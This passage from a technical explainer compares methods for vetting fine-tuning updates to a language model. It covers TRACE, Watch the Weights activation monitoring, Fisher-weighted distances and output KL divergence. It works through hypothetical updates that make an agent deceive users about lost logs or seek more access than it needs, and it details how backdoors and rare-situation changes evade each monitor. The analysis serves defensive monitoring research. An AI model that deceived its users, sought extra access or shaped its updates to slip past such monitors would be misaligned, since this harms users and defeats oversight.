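| CANARY | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the rival methods. Bao and colleagues had to rebuild CANARY from its published description. Their version of the singular-vector method uses different matrices from the original and does not monitor live inputs, as the original does.

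TRACE's advantage over the norm is greatest when few training examples are harmful. When 5% were harmful, TRACE distinguished the resulting models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.605 for the norm. At 1%, the AUROCs were 0.718 and 0.500. The norm reached 0.963 at 100%, so it does detect harmful training when harmful examples dominate. In larger runs with 10,000 varied examples, TRACE remained closely correlated with the harmful share, at 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

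The score depends much more on the share of harmful examples than on their number, so a few thousand harmful examples could be hard to detect in a very large, otherwise harmless dataset. The score also ignores the size of the update, so it can show which kind of training the movement resembles but not how far the model has moved.

Bao and colleagues tested behaviour separately by attacking 300 of their models with four methods for eliciting harmful answers. Models with higher scores produced harmful answers more often, with Spearman correlations of 0.716 to 0.931. Much of this came from differences between the kinds of training, and the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.52 after the team controlled for training objective and stage. TRACE is better at identifying what a model was trained to do than at predicting how strongly the training affected its behaviour.

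### What TRACE needs

TRACE requires the team to know in advance which harm to look for and to deliberately train reference models that exhibit it. Four to eight models per objective gave nearly the same results as the full set of 16, which means 12 to 24 short fine-tuning runs for each vetted checkpoint. For small models, these runs need only modest compute.

A test on backdoors shows the consequences. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers to any prompt containing the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". When half the training examples were poisoned, the models gave toxic answers to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it. Across a range of poisoning rates, the original TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually rated the backdoored models as less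 harmful than clean ones. Adding a third prototype, built from 24 backdoored models for each base model, raised the AUROC to 0.721, while a prototype built from eight gave only about 0.35.

Matching the fine-tuning method is less important. Prototypes made with LoRA ranked fully fine-tuned models almost as well, with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991, even though the harmful directions found by the two methods had a cosine of only 0.003 to 0.006 for three of the four models. An overlap this small can still carry information, because the vectors have hundreds of millions of entries, and two random vectors of that length would typically have a cosine of around 0.00004. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether TRACE works for reinforcement learning, which many developers use for their latest updates.

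### Watching for new directions

Watch the Weights needs no harmful reference models. Zhong and Raghunathan start with the singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into separate directions and ranks them by strength. The 2-by-2 example has two directions, (1, 1) with strength 0.03 and (1, −1) with strength 0.01. In a real model, they take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, because the update changes the activations most along these directions.

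While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine between each token's activation and each of these directions. It records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary traffic and flags any input that falls outside that range. With t directions and n ordinary inputs including the new one, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because in each direction the new input has a 1/n chance of having the highest value and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1% takes about 256,000 inputs.

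On most of the backdoored models, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the trigger, with a false positive rate below 1% on ordinary traffic. On the one exception, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think it missed more there because that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic and had widened the normal range. On models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that topic.

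The strongest directions can also reflect superficial patterns. In Qwen 2.5, many were linked to emoji, and the model used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts. An unusual activation shows that an input is engaging something the update changed, but a person still has to find out whether the change matters.

### The three test updates

The norm is a poor guide to all three test updates. The style update changes almost every answer, and long training on short answers could easily give it the largest norm. The conditional update's norm could be large or small depending on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which determines how badly the agent behaves when a log is lost.

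TRACE should give the style update a low score, provided that the harmful reference answers aren't unusually short. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, the average length of the training answers partly distinguished harmful from harmless training at a harmful share of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70. But after they controlled for length, the correlation between the score and the harmful share was still at least 0.95.

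The broad update needs different prototypes, because talking a user into giving the agent more access than it needs differs from complying with a harmful request. The team would have to train reference models to be self-interested. A direction-based measure would then have a reasonable chance of detecting the update, since the same tendency shapes the agent's behaviour in every situation, though the small size of the change may make this harder.

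The conditional update resembles a backdoor, so TRACE could rate it as safer than an ordinary update unless the reference models include similar cases. Watch the Weights is more promising, but a lost log is a situation rather than a fixed string of text, so its results for forgotten topics, with detection rates as low as 36%, may be a better guide than its results for backdoors. The monitor also has to process such a conversation before it can flag one, and in this example only one conversation in 10,000 involves a lost log.

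## Weighting parameter changes by Fisher information

Unweighted distances ignore how much each parameter affects the model's output. Fisher information measures this sensitivity. Weighting the parameter changes by it approximates KL divergence, so the result estimates how far the output probabilities have moved.

### What the Fisher matrix contains

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the vetted checkpoint gives output y to prompt x. The gradient g lists how fast log p(y | x) rises as each parameter increases. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines the Fisher information matrix as an average over prompts and outputs:

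F = E[g gᵀ]

Here g gᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of g. The prompts come from a chosen set, and the model itself generates the outputs. A large entry on the diagonal of F means that the outputs are sensitive to the corresponding parameter. Each entry off the diagonal measures how much the effects of two parameters reinforce or cancel each other.

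The simplest case is a coin whose only parameter is its logit z, with a probability of heads of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient is 1 − p when the coin lands heads and −p when it lands tails, so

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At a logit of 0, p is 0.5 and F is 0.25. When p is 0.01, F is 0.0099, because a small shift in the logit barely changes a probability that is already close to zero.

### From KL divergence to a squared distance

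Let d be the list of changes to the parameters. For one prompt, the KL divergence from the vetted checkpoint to the updated model is the average of log p(y) − log p′(y) over outputs y sampled from the vetted checkpoint, where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities of y under the vetted checkpoint and the updated model. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats.

1. **Expand.** For small d, log p′(y) is about log p(y) + dᵀg + ½dᵀHd. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of log p(y), which show how the gradient itself changes.
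2. **Substitute.** The two log p(y) terms cancel, which leaves KL ≈ −dᵀE[g] − ½dᵀE[H]d.
3. **Remove the first-order term.** The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Averaging multiplies it by p again, so E[g] is the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.
4. **Simplify the second-order term.** H equals the second derivatives of p divided by p, minus g gᵀ. The first part averages to 0 for the same reason as before, so E[H] = −F.

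The result, averaged over the prompts, is

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

The first-order term vanishes because KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two models are identical. It is therefore at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero.

Suppose a model has two parameters with Fisher values of 4 and 0.01 and no interaction between them. Moving the first by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats. Moving the second by 1, ten times as far, produces about ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats, a quarter as much.

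Like the unweighted norms, the formula gives the same result when the sign of every change is reversed, so it can't distinguish a small step towards honesty from the same step in reverse.

### When the step is too large

The formula is accurate only near the vetted checkpoint. If the coin's logit moves from 0 to 0.2, the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 nats, and the exact KL divergence is also 0.005. If the logit moves from 0 to 4, the formula gives 2 nats, but the exact figure is 1.33. The direction of comparison also matters for large steps. Martens shows that forward and reverse KL have the same second-order term, so they nearly agree for small steps, but for the step to 4, forward KL is 1.33 nats and reverse KL is 0.60.

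The formula can also underestimate a change, which is worse for a safety monitor. The conditional update from the earlier example raises the chance of deception from 1% to 90% when a log is lost. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a logit shift of 6.8. The formula gives 0.23 nats and the exact figure is 2.22, so the formula misses about nine tenths of the change. This is because it applies the vetted checkpoint's sensitivity to the whole shift, and that sensitivity is low because the checkpoint almost never deceives.

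### Making the matrix affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with 64 billion billion entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the full matrix as still too expensive to estimate and store for large language models. The usual solution is to keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per parameter. The distance then becomes

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ dᵢ²

A team computes the Fisher diagonal once, at the vetted checkpoint, by running the reference prompts and squaring the gradients. Each later comparison needs only the old value, the new value and the Fisher value for each parameter. For the 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, that means reading three 16 GB files, without running any prompts.

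The diagonal formula leaves out interactions between parameters. Suppose the coin's logit is the sum of 100 parameters and starts at 0, and an update raises each parameter by 0.01. The logit rises by 1, and the full formula gives 0.125 nats. The diagonal formula gives 0.00125 nats, a hundredth of that, because it treats the 100 changes as unrelated. If half of the parameters rise by 0.01 and half fall by 0.01, the logit doesn't change, but the diagonal formula still gives 0.00125 nats. Fine-tuning can produce many small changes that work together, so underestimates like the first are a real danger.

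Kronecker-factored approximations keep some of the interactions. The best known is K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015. For one layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations a that enter the layer, and the gradient u at the layer's outputs. K-FAC stores the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and U = E[uuᵀ] separately, as if the two vectors were independent. If ΔW is the change to the layer's weight matrix, the layer's share of the distance is

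½ tr(ΔWᵀ U ΔW A)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, A and U have 34 million entries between them, while the exact Fisher block for the same layer has 281 trillion. In its simplest form, K-FAC still ignores interactions between layers.

A team can account for every interaction between parameters without storing the full matrix. The quantity dᵀFd is the average of (g · d)², and Martens describes how to multiply F by a given vector using passes through the network. But this requires running the prompts again for every update. If the team is going to do that much computation, it might as well run the updated model and measure the KL divergence itself, without any approximation. The diagonal is attractive mainly because it avoids those runs.

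### Whose outputs to average over

The definition of F uses outputs sampled from the model. Many programs instead use the answers in a dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher is a poor substitute. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 99%. The true Fisher information with respect to the logit is 0.0099. If the dataset's answer is "No", the gradient is 0.01 and the empirical Fisher is its square, 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. If the dataset's answer is "Yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.98, which is 99 times too large.

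When a model fits its data perfectly, the empirical Fisher is zero everywhere, so the distance is zero too. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that after training had converged, a penalty using squared training gradients was only about a ten-thousandth the size of the main training loss and had no effect. The workaround was to compute the Fisher values earlier, at the tenth pass through the data. A safety team can't do that because its reference point has to be the finished model it tested. The better remedy is to sample one output from the model for each prompt, which Kunstner and colleagues note gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

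The choice of how to compute the Fisher diagonal also affects results. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five methods on a network trained on five image-recognition tasks in a row. The training used the Fisher values to protect what the network had already learned.

| Method | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.9% | 972 s |
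| Exact, 500 images per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label per image | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, gradients combined in batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No protection | 69.5% | 627 s |

All five methods helped a great deal, and exact computation on a small sample was nearly as accurate as on the full dataset. The exact method is rarely practical for language models, because it needs a separate gradient for every possible output, and the vocabulary can have 128,000 tokens.

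The batched method, which van de Ven believes is the most common in this field, adds up the gradients in a batch before squaring them. On an easier set of tasks, it was as accurate as the exact method, but only after he made the penalty orders of magnitude stronger. This difference in scale would be a serious problem for a monitor, because a team that sets its alarm at 0.1 nats using one method can't keep that threshold after switching to another.

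### From natural gradient to elastic weight consolidation

Researchers in machine learning first used the Fisher matrix to train models. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that reduces the error most for a given distance in weight space. In the 1990s Shun-ichi Amari proposed the natural gradient, which measures the step by KL divergence instead. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F, so the model moves further along directions that barely affect its outputs.

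The idea became a distance from a fixed checkpoint in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed to stop a network from forgetting old tasks. While the network learns a new task, EWC adds a penalty to its training loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty equals the diagonal approximation to KL divergence. Kirkpatrick's team compares the penalty to springs that tie the parameters to their old values, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter most.

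The team trained a network on three tasks in a row. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels the team had shuffled in a different fixed way. With an equal penalty on changes to every parameter, the network kept much of the first task but couldn't learn the later ones properly. With penalties weighted by Fisher information, it learned all three. The team also trained an agent to play a single Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. The agent's score held up better when the noise fell mostly on parameters with low Fisher values than when it fell equally on all of them, which is direct evidence that Fisher values help identify which changes affect performance.

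The weighted distance has a mixed record as a measure of forgetting. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, it explained 58% of the variation in forgetting.

### Fisher weighting in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model while training it on Lithuanian web text. They computed the empirical Fisher from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The model trained with EWC kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five, whereas scores fell sharply without EWC. They acknowledge that the choice of MMLU still needs a theoretical justification.

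These distances are hard to interpret, as the range of penalty strengths (λ) shows. Šliogeris and colleagues needed a λ above a million to keep the model's skill at school mathematics, while *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), which uses EWC as a baseline for language models, sets it to 0.5. Differences in models, tasks and ways of computing F may all contribute, but these values don't establish a standard distance that counts as "too far".

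Computing the diagonal may come to require almost no extra computation, because the Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of squared gradients during training. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) shows that this average can replace the Fisher values in EWC. Both versions of EWC worked significantly better than giving every parameter the same weight. However, the running average reflects the data the model saw late in training, which may have little to do with the behaviour a safety team cares about.

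Other recent work averages Fisher information over deliberately chosen inputs. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses data that represent the abilities a model should keep, and selects new training documents based on the result. For safety, Guo and colleagues estimate a Fisher matrix from harmful requests paired with refusals. To second order, the damage to refusals depends on how much of the update lies along the matrix's most sensitive directions and how sensitive those directions are.

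In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of measure can identify dangerous updates. They fine-tuned two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. To measure the updates, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used random projections to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. They compressed the weight changes in the same way and calculated dᵀFd, which they call the overlap score.

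When the team trained all the weights, the overlap score generally distinguished the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. In the Llama model, ordinary datasets produced harmfulness ratings of 1.4 to 1.8, while risky financial advice and bad medical advice produced 3.8 and 3.7 and also had high overlap scores. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that the team had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on this set raised the harmfulness rating to 3.7, but its overlap score was not clearly different from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the instructions may explain this.

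With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. The team attributes this to LoRA introducing new strong directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. This seriously limits the score's use for monitoring, because many developers fine-tune with LoRA.

Springer and colleagues also argue that an early reading can be falsely reassuring. Under their assumptions, an update starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends its path towards them. Movement along those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by at least 16. The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights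 change, so a matrix computed at the vetted checkpoint gradually becomes out of date.

### Parameters that matter only in unsampled situations

Suppose the hypothetical agent has a parameter w that affects its behaviour only when a task has failed and the log is lost. The gradient entry for w is then zero on every other prompt, so if the reference prompts include no lost logs, the Fisher value of w is exactly zero. The conditional update can shift w by 6.8, enough to raise the chance of deception from 1% to 90%, and the distance will still be ½ × 0 × 6.8² = 0.

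This outcome is likely because only one conversation in 10,000 involves a lost log, so 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic have a 90% chance of including none. Averaging over all traffic would hardly help, because the Fisher value of w would be 0.0001 × 0.0099, or about one millionth.

The same simplified approach gives rough figures for the other two updates. The broad update raises the chance of a self-serving action from 1% to 3% everywhere, a logit shift of 1.1. For the style update, suppose the model writes 20-word sentences and decides after each one whether to stop. The vetted checkpoint averages 200 words per answer, so it makes this decision ten times per answer on average, with a 10% chance of stopping each time. Cutting the average answer to 80 words raises that chance to 25%.

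| Update | Distance per conversation, averaged over all traffic |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.54 nats |
| Broad | 0.006 nats |
| Conditional | 0.00002 nats |

The style update, which changes none of the agent's choices, scores about 90 times higher than the broad update and more than 20,000 times higher than the conditional one. Fisher weighting discounts changes to parameters that have little effect on the outputs, but it does not distinguish effects on honesty from effects on length.

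Real networks share parameters across situations, so few parameters would be as specialized as w. But a combination of parameters can behave the same way if their effects cancel on every sampled prompt and add up on an unsampled one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that changing parameters can hurt performance even where the calculated sensitivity is zero. They added noise to a game-playing agent's parameters only along directions with no Fisher information, which should have left its score unchanged. The score fell as much as it did with noise that favoured parameters with low Fisher values. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

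Adding lost-log prompts to the reference set would fix the problem in this example. The conditional update scores 0.23 nats when averaged over those prompts alone, which is easy to see. But a team that knew to write those prompts could also give them to both models and read the answers.

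## Output KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts

A team willing to run the updated model can use its outputs to measure KL divergence without the errors of the Fisher approximation. Developers have long tracked the same quantity during reinforcement learning. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to train language models on human feedback used a target KL divergence from the starting model and adjusted a penalty to keep the divergence near that target.

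### One token

Suppose the vetted checkpoint gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the updated model gives it qᵢ. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* describes log(pᵢ/qᵢ) as the information that one draw provides for distinguishing the two distributions. KL divergence is the average of this quantity over draws from the first distribution:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

In the earlier example, a backup has failed and the user asks whether it finished. The first token of the answer has these probabilities:

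| Token | Vetted checkpoint, p | Updated model, q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.844 | 0.690 | 0.202 | 0.170 |
| Yes | 0.114 | 0.254 | −0.798 | −0.091 |
| It | 0.042 | 0.057 | −0.298 | −0.013 |

The last column adds up to 0.066 nats. The total is never negative, although single tokens can contribute negative amounts. To give a rough sense of scale, suppose a tester sees only first tokens from the vetted checkpoint. The tester would need about 45 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from the checkpoint rather than the updated model, because log 20 is 3.0 and each token adds 0.066 on average.

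### Whole responses

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum. This leads to the chain rule:

KL(whole response) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + …]

Here KLₙ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at position n, given the text so far, and E averages over responses that the vetted checkpoint writes. Suppose every answer has two tokens, and the second-token divergence is 0.02 nats after "No", 0.30 after "Yes" and 0.10 after "It". The second token adds 0.844 × 0.02 + 0.114 × 0.30 + 0.042 × 0.10 = 0.055 nats, which brings the total to 0.12. The models differ most after "Yes", but that divergence has a weight of only 0.114 because the vetted checkpoint seldom writes "Yes".

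A response can be any length, so there are infinitely many possible responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that nobody can expect to compute the sum over them exactly. Teams estimate it from samples, and several choices affect the estimate.

### Forward or reverse

Forward KL averages over the vetted checkpoint's outputs, and reverse KL averages over the updated model's. For the first token in the example, forward KL is 0.066 nats and reverse KL is 0.080.

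Forward and reverse KL differ much more when a behaviour appears or disappears. Suppose the vetted checkpoint takes some action once in a million responses and the updated model takes it once in a hundred. Forward KL is 0.010 nats and reverse KL is 0.082. If the rate instead falls from once in a hundred to once in a million, the two values swap. Reverse KL is therefore better at revealing new behaviour, which is what safety teams usually fear, and forward KL is better at revealing lost behaviour.

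Forward KL takes less compute, however. The team can save one set of responses from the vetted checkpoint and run each updated model over them, with one forward pass per response. For reverse KL, every updated model has to generate new responses, which the vetted checkpoint then scores.

### Whose text, and how much of it

Some teams score both models on text that neither model wrote, such as web pages or benchmark answers. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the widely used k3 estimator still gives a nonnegative divergence on such text, but it estimates neither forward nor reverse KL.

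Divergence also grows with the length of the answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 30-token answer has a divergence of 0.3 nats and a 300-token answer has 3 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide a large change at a decisive token. When the log is lost, the conditional update changes the choice between honesty and deception by 2.22 nats, which is only 0.007 nats per token in a 300-token answer.

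### Sampling error

The simplest estimator samples responses from one model and averages their log ratios. It is correct on average, but a small sample can give a negative estimate. In the backup example, a single sampled "Yes" gives −0.80.

John Schulman proposed a popular correction that adds q/p − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected result. It also makes every term nonnegative, so the term for "Yes" changes from −0.80 to 0.42.

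Amini and colleagues recommend Rao-Blackwellization instead. This method samples responses in the same way, but at each position it uses the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary rather than the log ratio of the sampled token. The models already compute the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so the method adds little computation. In the one-token example, it gives 0.066 with no sampling error.

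They compared the methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and samples from the fine-tuned model. With one response per prompt, the simple estimator averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. Schulman's version averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model considered far more probable, which made the ratio of the two probabilities enormous. A monitor that uses this estimator could therefore raise an alarm over a single unusual response.

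### Missing probabilities

Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens at each position cuts storage for the 1,000 reference prompts from about 128 GB to about 60 MB. Many services that return log probabilities provide them for at most 20 tokens per position.

One solution is to treat all the remaining tokens as a single token. Merging "Yes" and "It" in the example lowers the divergence from 0.066 to 0.063 nats. Merging tokens cannot increase KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound. But a new behaviour may begin with a token that the vetted checkpoint hardly ever used, and merging can hide the rise in that token's probability if other rare tokens become less likely.

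### Which prompts

The final number is also an average over the reference prompts, so a situation that is rare among them has little weight. Researchers who study forgetting have used different kinds of prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on inputs from the task the model was learning, while *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures forward KL on tasks whose skills the model is supposed to retain. A safety team would normally fix its prompts in advance so it can compare successive updates.

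### RL's Razor

The best-known evidence that KL divergence predicts something important comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who asked why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the model succeeded, with no KL penalty.

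For each task, the team trained dozens of models with different settings. It then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. It tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' older skills. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

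Finding out what predicts forgetting required far more training runs than the team could do with language models, so it built a small image network with three layers. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so "2" and "8" were equally correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

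They tried many measures and fitted a quadratic curve to each. The table gives the R-squared values for the small network.

| Measure of change | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |
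| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0.15 in the backup example.

The team also checked whether KL was more than a by-product of the training method. Two supervised datasets with different but equally correct labels led to different amounts of forgetting, but forgetting plotted against KL fell on the same curve for both. The researchers then calculated the correct labels closest in KL to the network's original answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

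This is strong evidence about forgetting in the small network, but it doesn't carry over easily to safety monitoring. Shenfeld and colleagues made the full comparison of measures only in that network. They attribute the weaker fit with language models, an R-squared of 0.71, to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The comparison is also uneven, because they calculated the Fisher values on old-task inputs and KL on new-task inputs. They didn't test a third option, a fixed set of reference prompts.

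Most importantly, forgetting is a loss of skill, not a change in disposition. In the digit task, before the extra training, an ideal version of the network would split its answers to an even digit equally among 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. One of the supervised datasets taught it to answer "0" every time. That produces a reverse KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats, even though every answer is still correct. Counting such changes helped to predict forgetting, but a monitor for dispositions should ignore a switch between equally good answers.

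### Later tests of the link with forgetting

Two 2026 papers found a weaker relationship. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between forward KL and the loss of other skills was only 0.52, or an R-squared of 0.27 for a linear fit.

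No single limit on KL would have separated the models that lost other skills from those that didn't. After reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles, a small Llama model had a KL of 70.6 and no loss of other skills. After supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, a small Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 but lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. Two of the tests for forgetting were safety datasets, which makes this experiment more relevant to dispositions than most. But the reported loss is an average over all the tests, so it doesn't show how well KL predicts the safety results alone.

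Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on documents containing new facts. For two starting models, they correlated per-token KL on the training domain with losses in instruction following and in mathematics. All four correlations were positive with synthetic news articles, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative with biomedical documents, as low as −0.55. Each is based on only six models, so values this size could easily be due to chance. These results don't refute the link between KL and capability loss, but they give it little support outside the settings where Shenfeld and colleagues found it.

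Experiments that penalize KL during training also give mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the benefit varied between models and datasets. In their tests on the news articles, a Qwen model's instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, and still fell to 69.8 with a fairly strong penalty.

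### Why reinforcement learning gives low readings

Chen and colleagues also use the terms forward and reverse KL, but they compare the trained model with an ideal model that has mastered the new task, not with the model before training. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL from the ideal model, which pushes the trained model to cover all of the ideal model's outputs. Reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which lets the trained model concentrate on some of those outputs and neglect others. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

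A simulation with bell curves suggests why it doesn't. The target has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single hump, it has to leave the old knowledge to reach the new task. When it has covered 90% of the new hump, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the model starts with two humps, reverse KL moves one and leaves the other largely intact, while forward KL loses 0.12 of the overlap with the old hump. Chen and colleagues argue that the two-hump model is closer to a real language model, which already has many kinds of behaviour.

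Shenfeld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by proving that, in an idealized setting, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to whichever successful model has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The model learns from its own outputs, so training mostly makes some of the outputs it already produces more common.

If flattering answers earn a higher reward, the same mathematics implies that training will produce a flattering model that is as close as possible to the original. A low KL after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect the training method more than the safety of the resulting model.

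### Why style dominates the average

The three test updates illustrate the problem. Suppose, as before, that the style update raises the chance of stopping after each sentence from 10% to 25%, which cuts the average answer from ten sentences to four. Forward KL for each decision about whether to stop is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.75) = 0.072 nats. The vetted checkpoint makes an average of ten such decisions per answer, for a total of 0.72 nats. The other two updates change one choice per conversation.

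| Update | Forward KL per conversation | Reverse KL per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.72 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Broad | 0.0092 nats | 0.013 nats |
| Conditional | 0.00022 nats | 0.00038 nats |

Measuring KL exactly gives the conditional update a score about ten times higher than the Fisher approximation did, but the updates rank in the same order. The style update still scores 79 times higher than the broad update in forward KL and 28 times higher in reverse KL. A real style update would also change the wording within sentences, which would widen the gap.

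This result follows from the chain rule, which adds up the divergence at every token. A long answer may contain hundreds of tokens that affect only the wording and one that determines whether the answer is honest. KL is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. An update that reduced the agent's rate of self-serving behavior from 3% to 1% would have a forward KL of 0.013 nats, slightly more than that of the broad update.

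### Three partial remedies

A team can limit the KL measurement to tokens that express a choice. For example, it could ask the agent to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and compare only that token. The style update scores zero if it leaves the probabilities of the two answers unchanged. The broad update scores 0.0092 nats, and the conditional update scores 2.22 nats on prompts about a lost log. This method takes little compute and needs no grader, but it works only where the team knows which token to examine. If an agent conceals a failure by leaving it out of a long report, no single token expresses that choice.

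Another approach is to compare what the responses mean. The team samples responses from both models, sorts them into kinds of action, such as "admits the failure" and "hides the failure", and calculates KL between the two sets of frequencies. If each response belongs to exactly one kind of action, the chain rule splits the total into two parts:

KL(responses) = KL(actions) + average KL(wording, given the action)

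The style update's 0.72 nats all belong to the second part, so comparing actions removes them, but it requires more sampling and grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 760 graded responses from each model. Software can instead turn each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compare the vectors. *KBF* (2026) notes that one such method, ZeroPrint, depends on the choice of embedding model and on a threshold that has to work across different configurations. Embeddings can also reflect tone and length, so some style changes can still affect the comparison.

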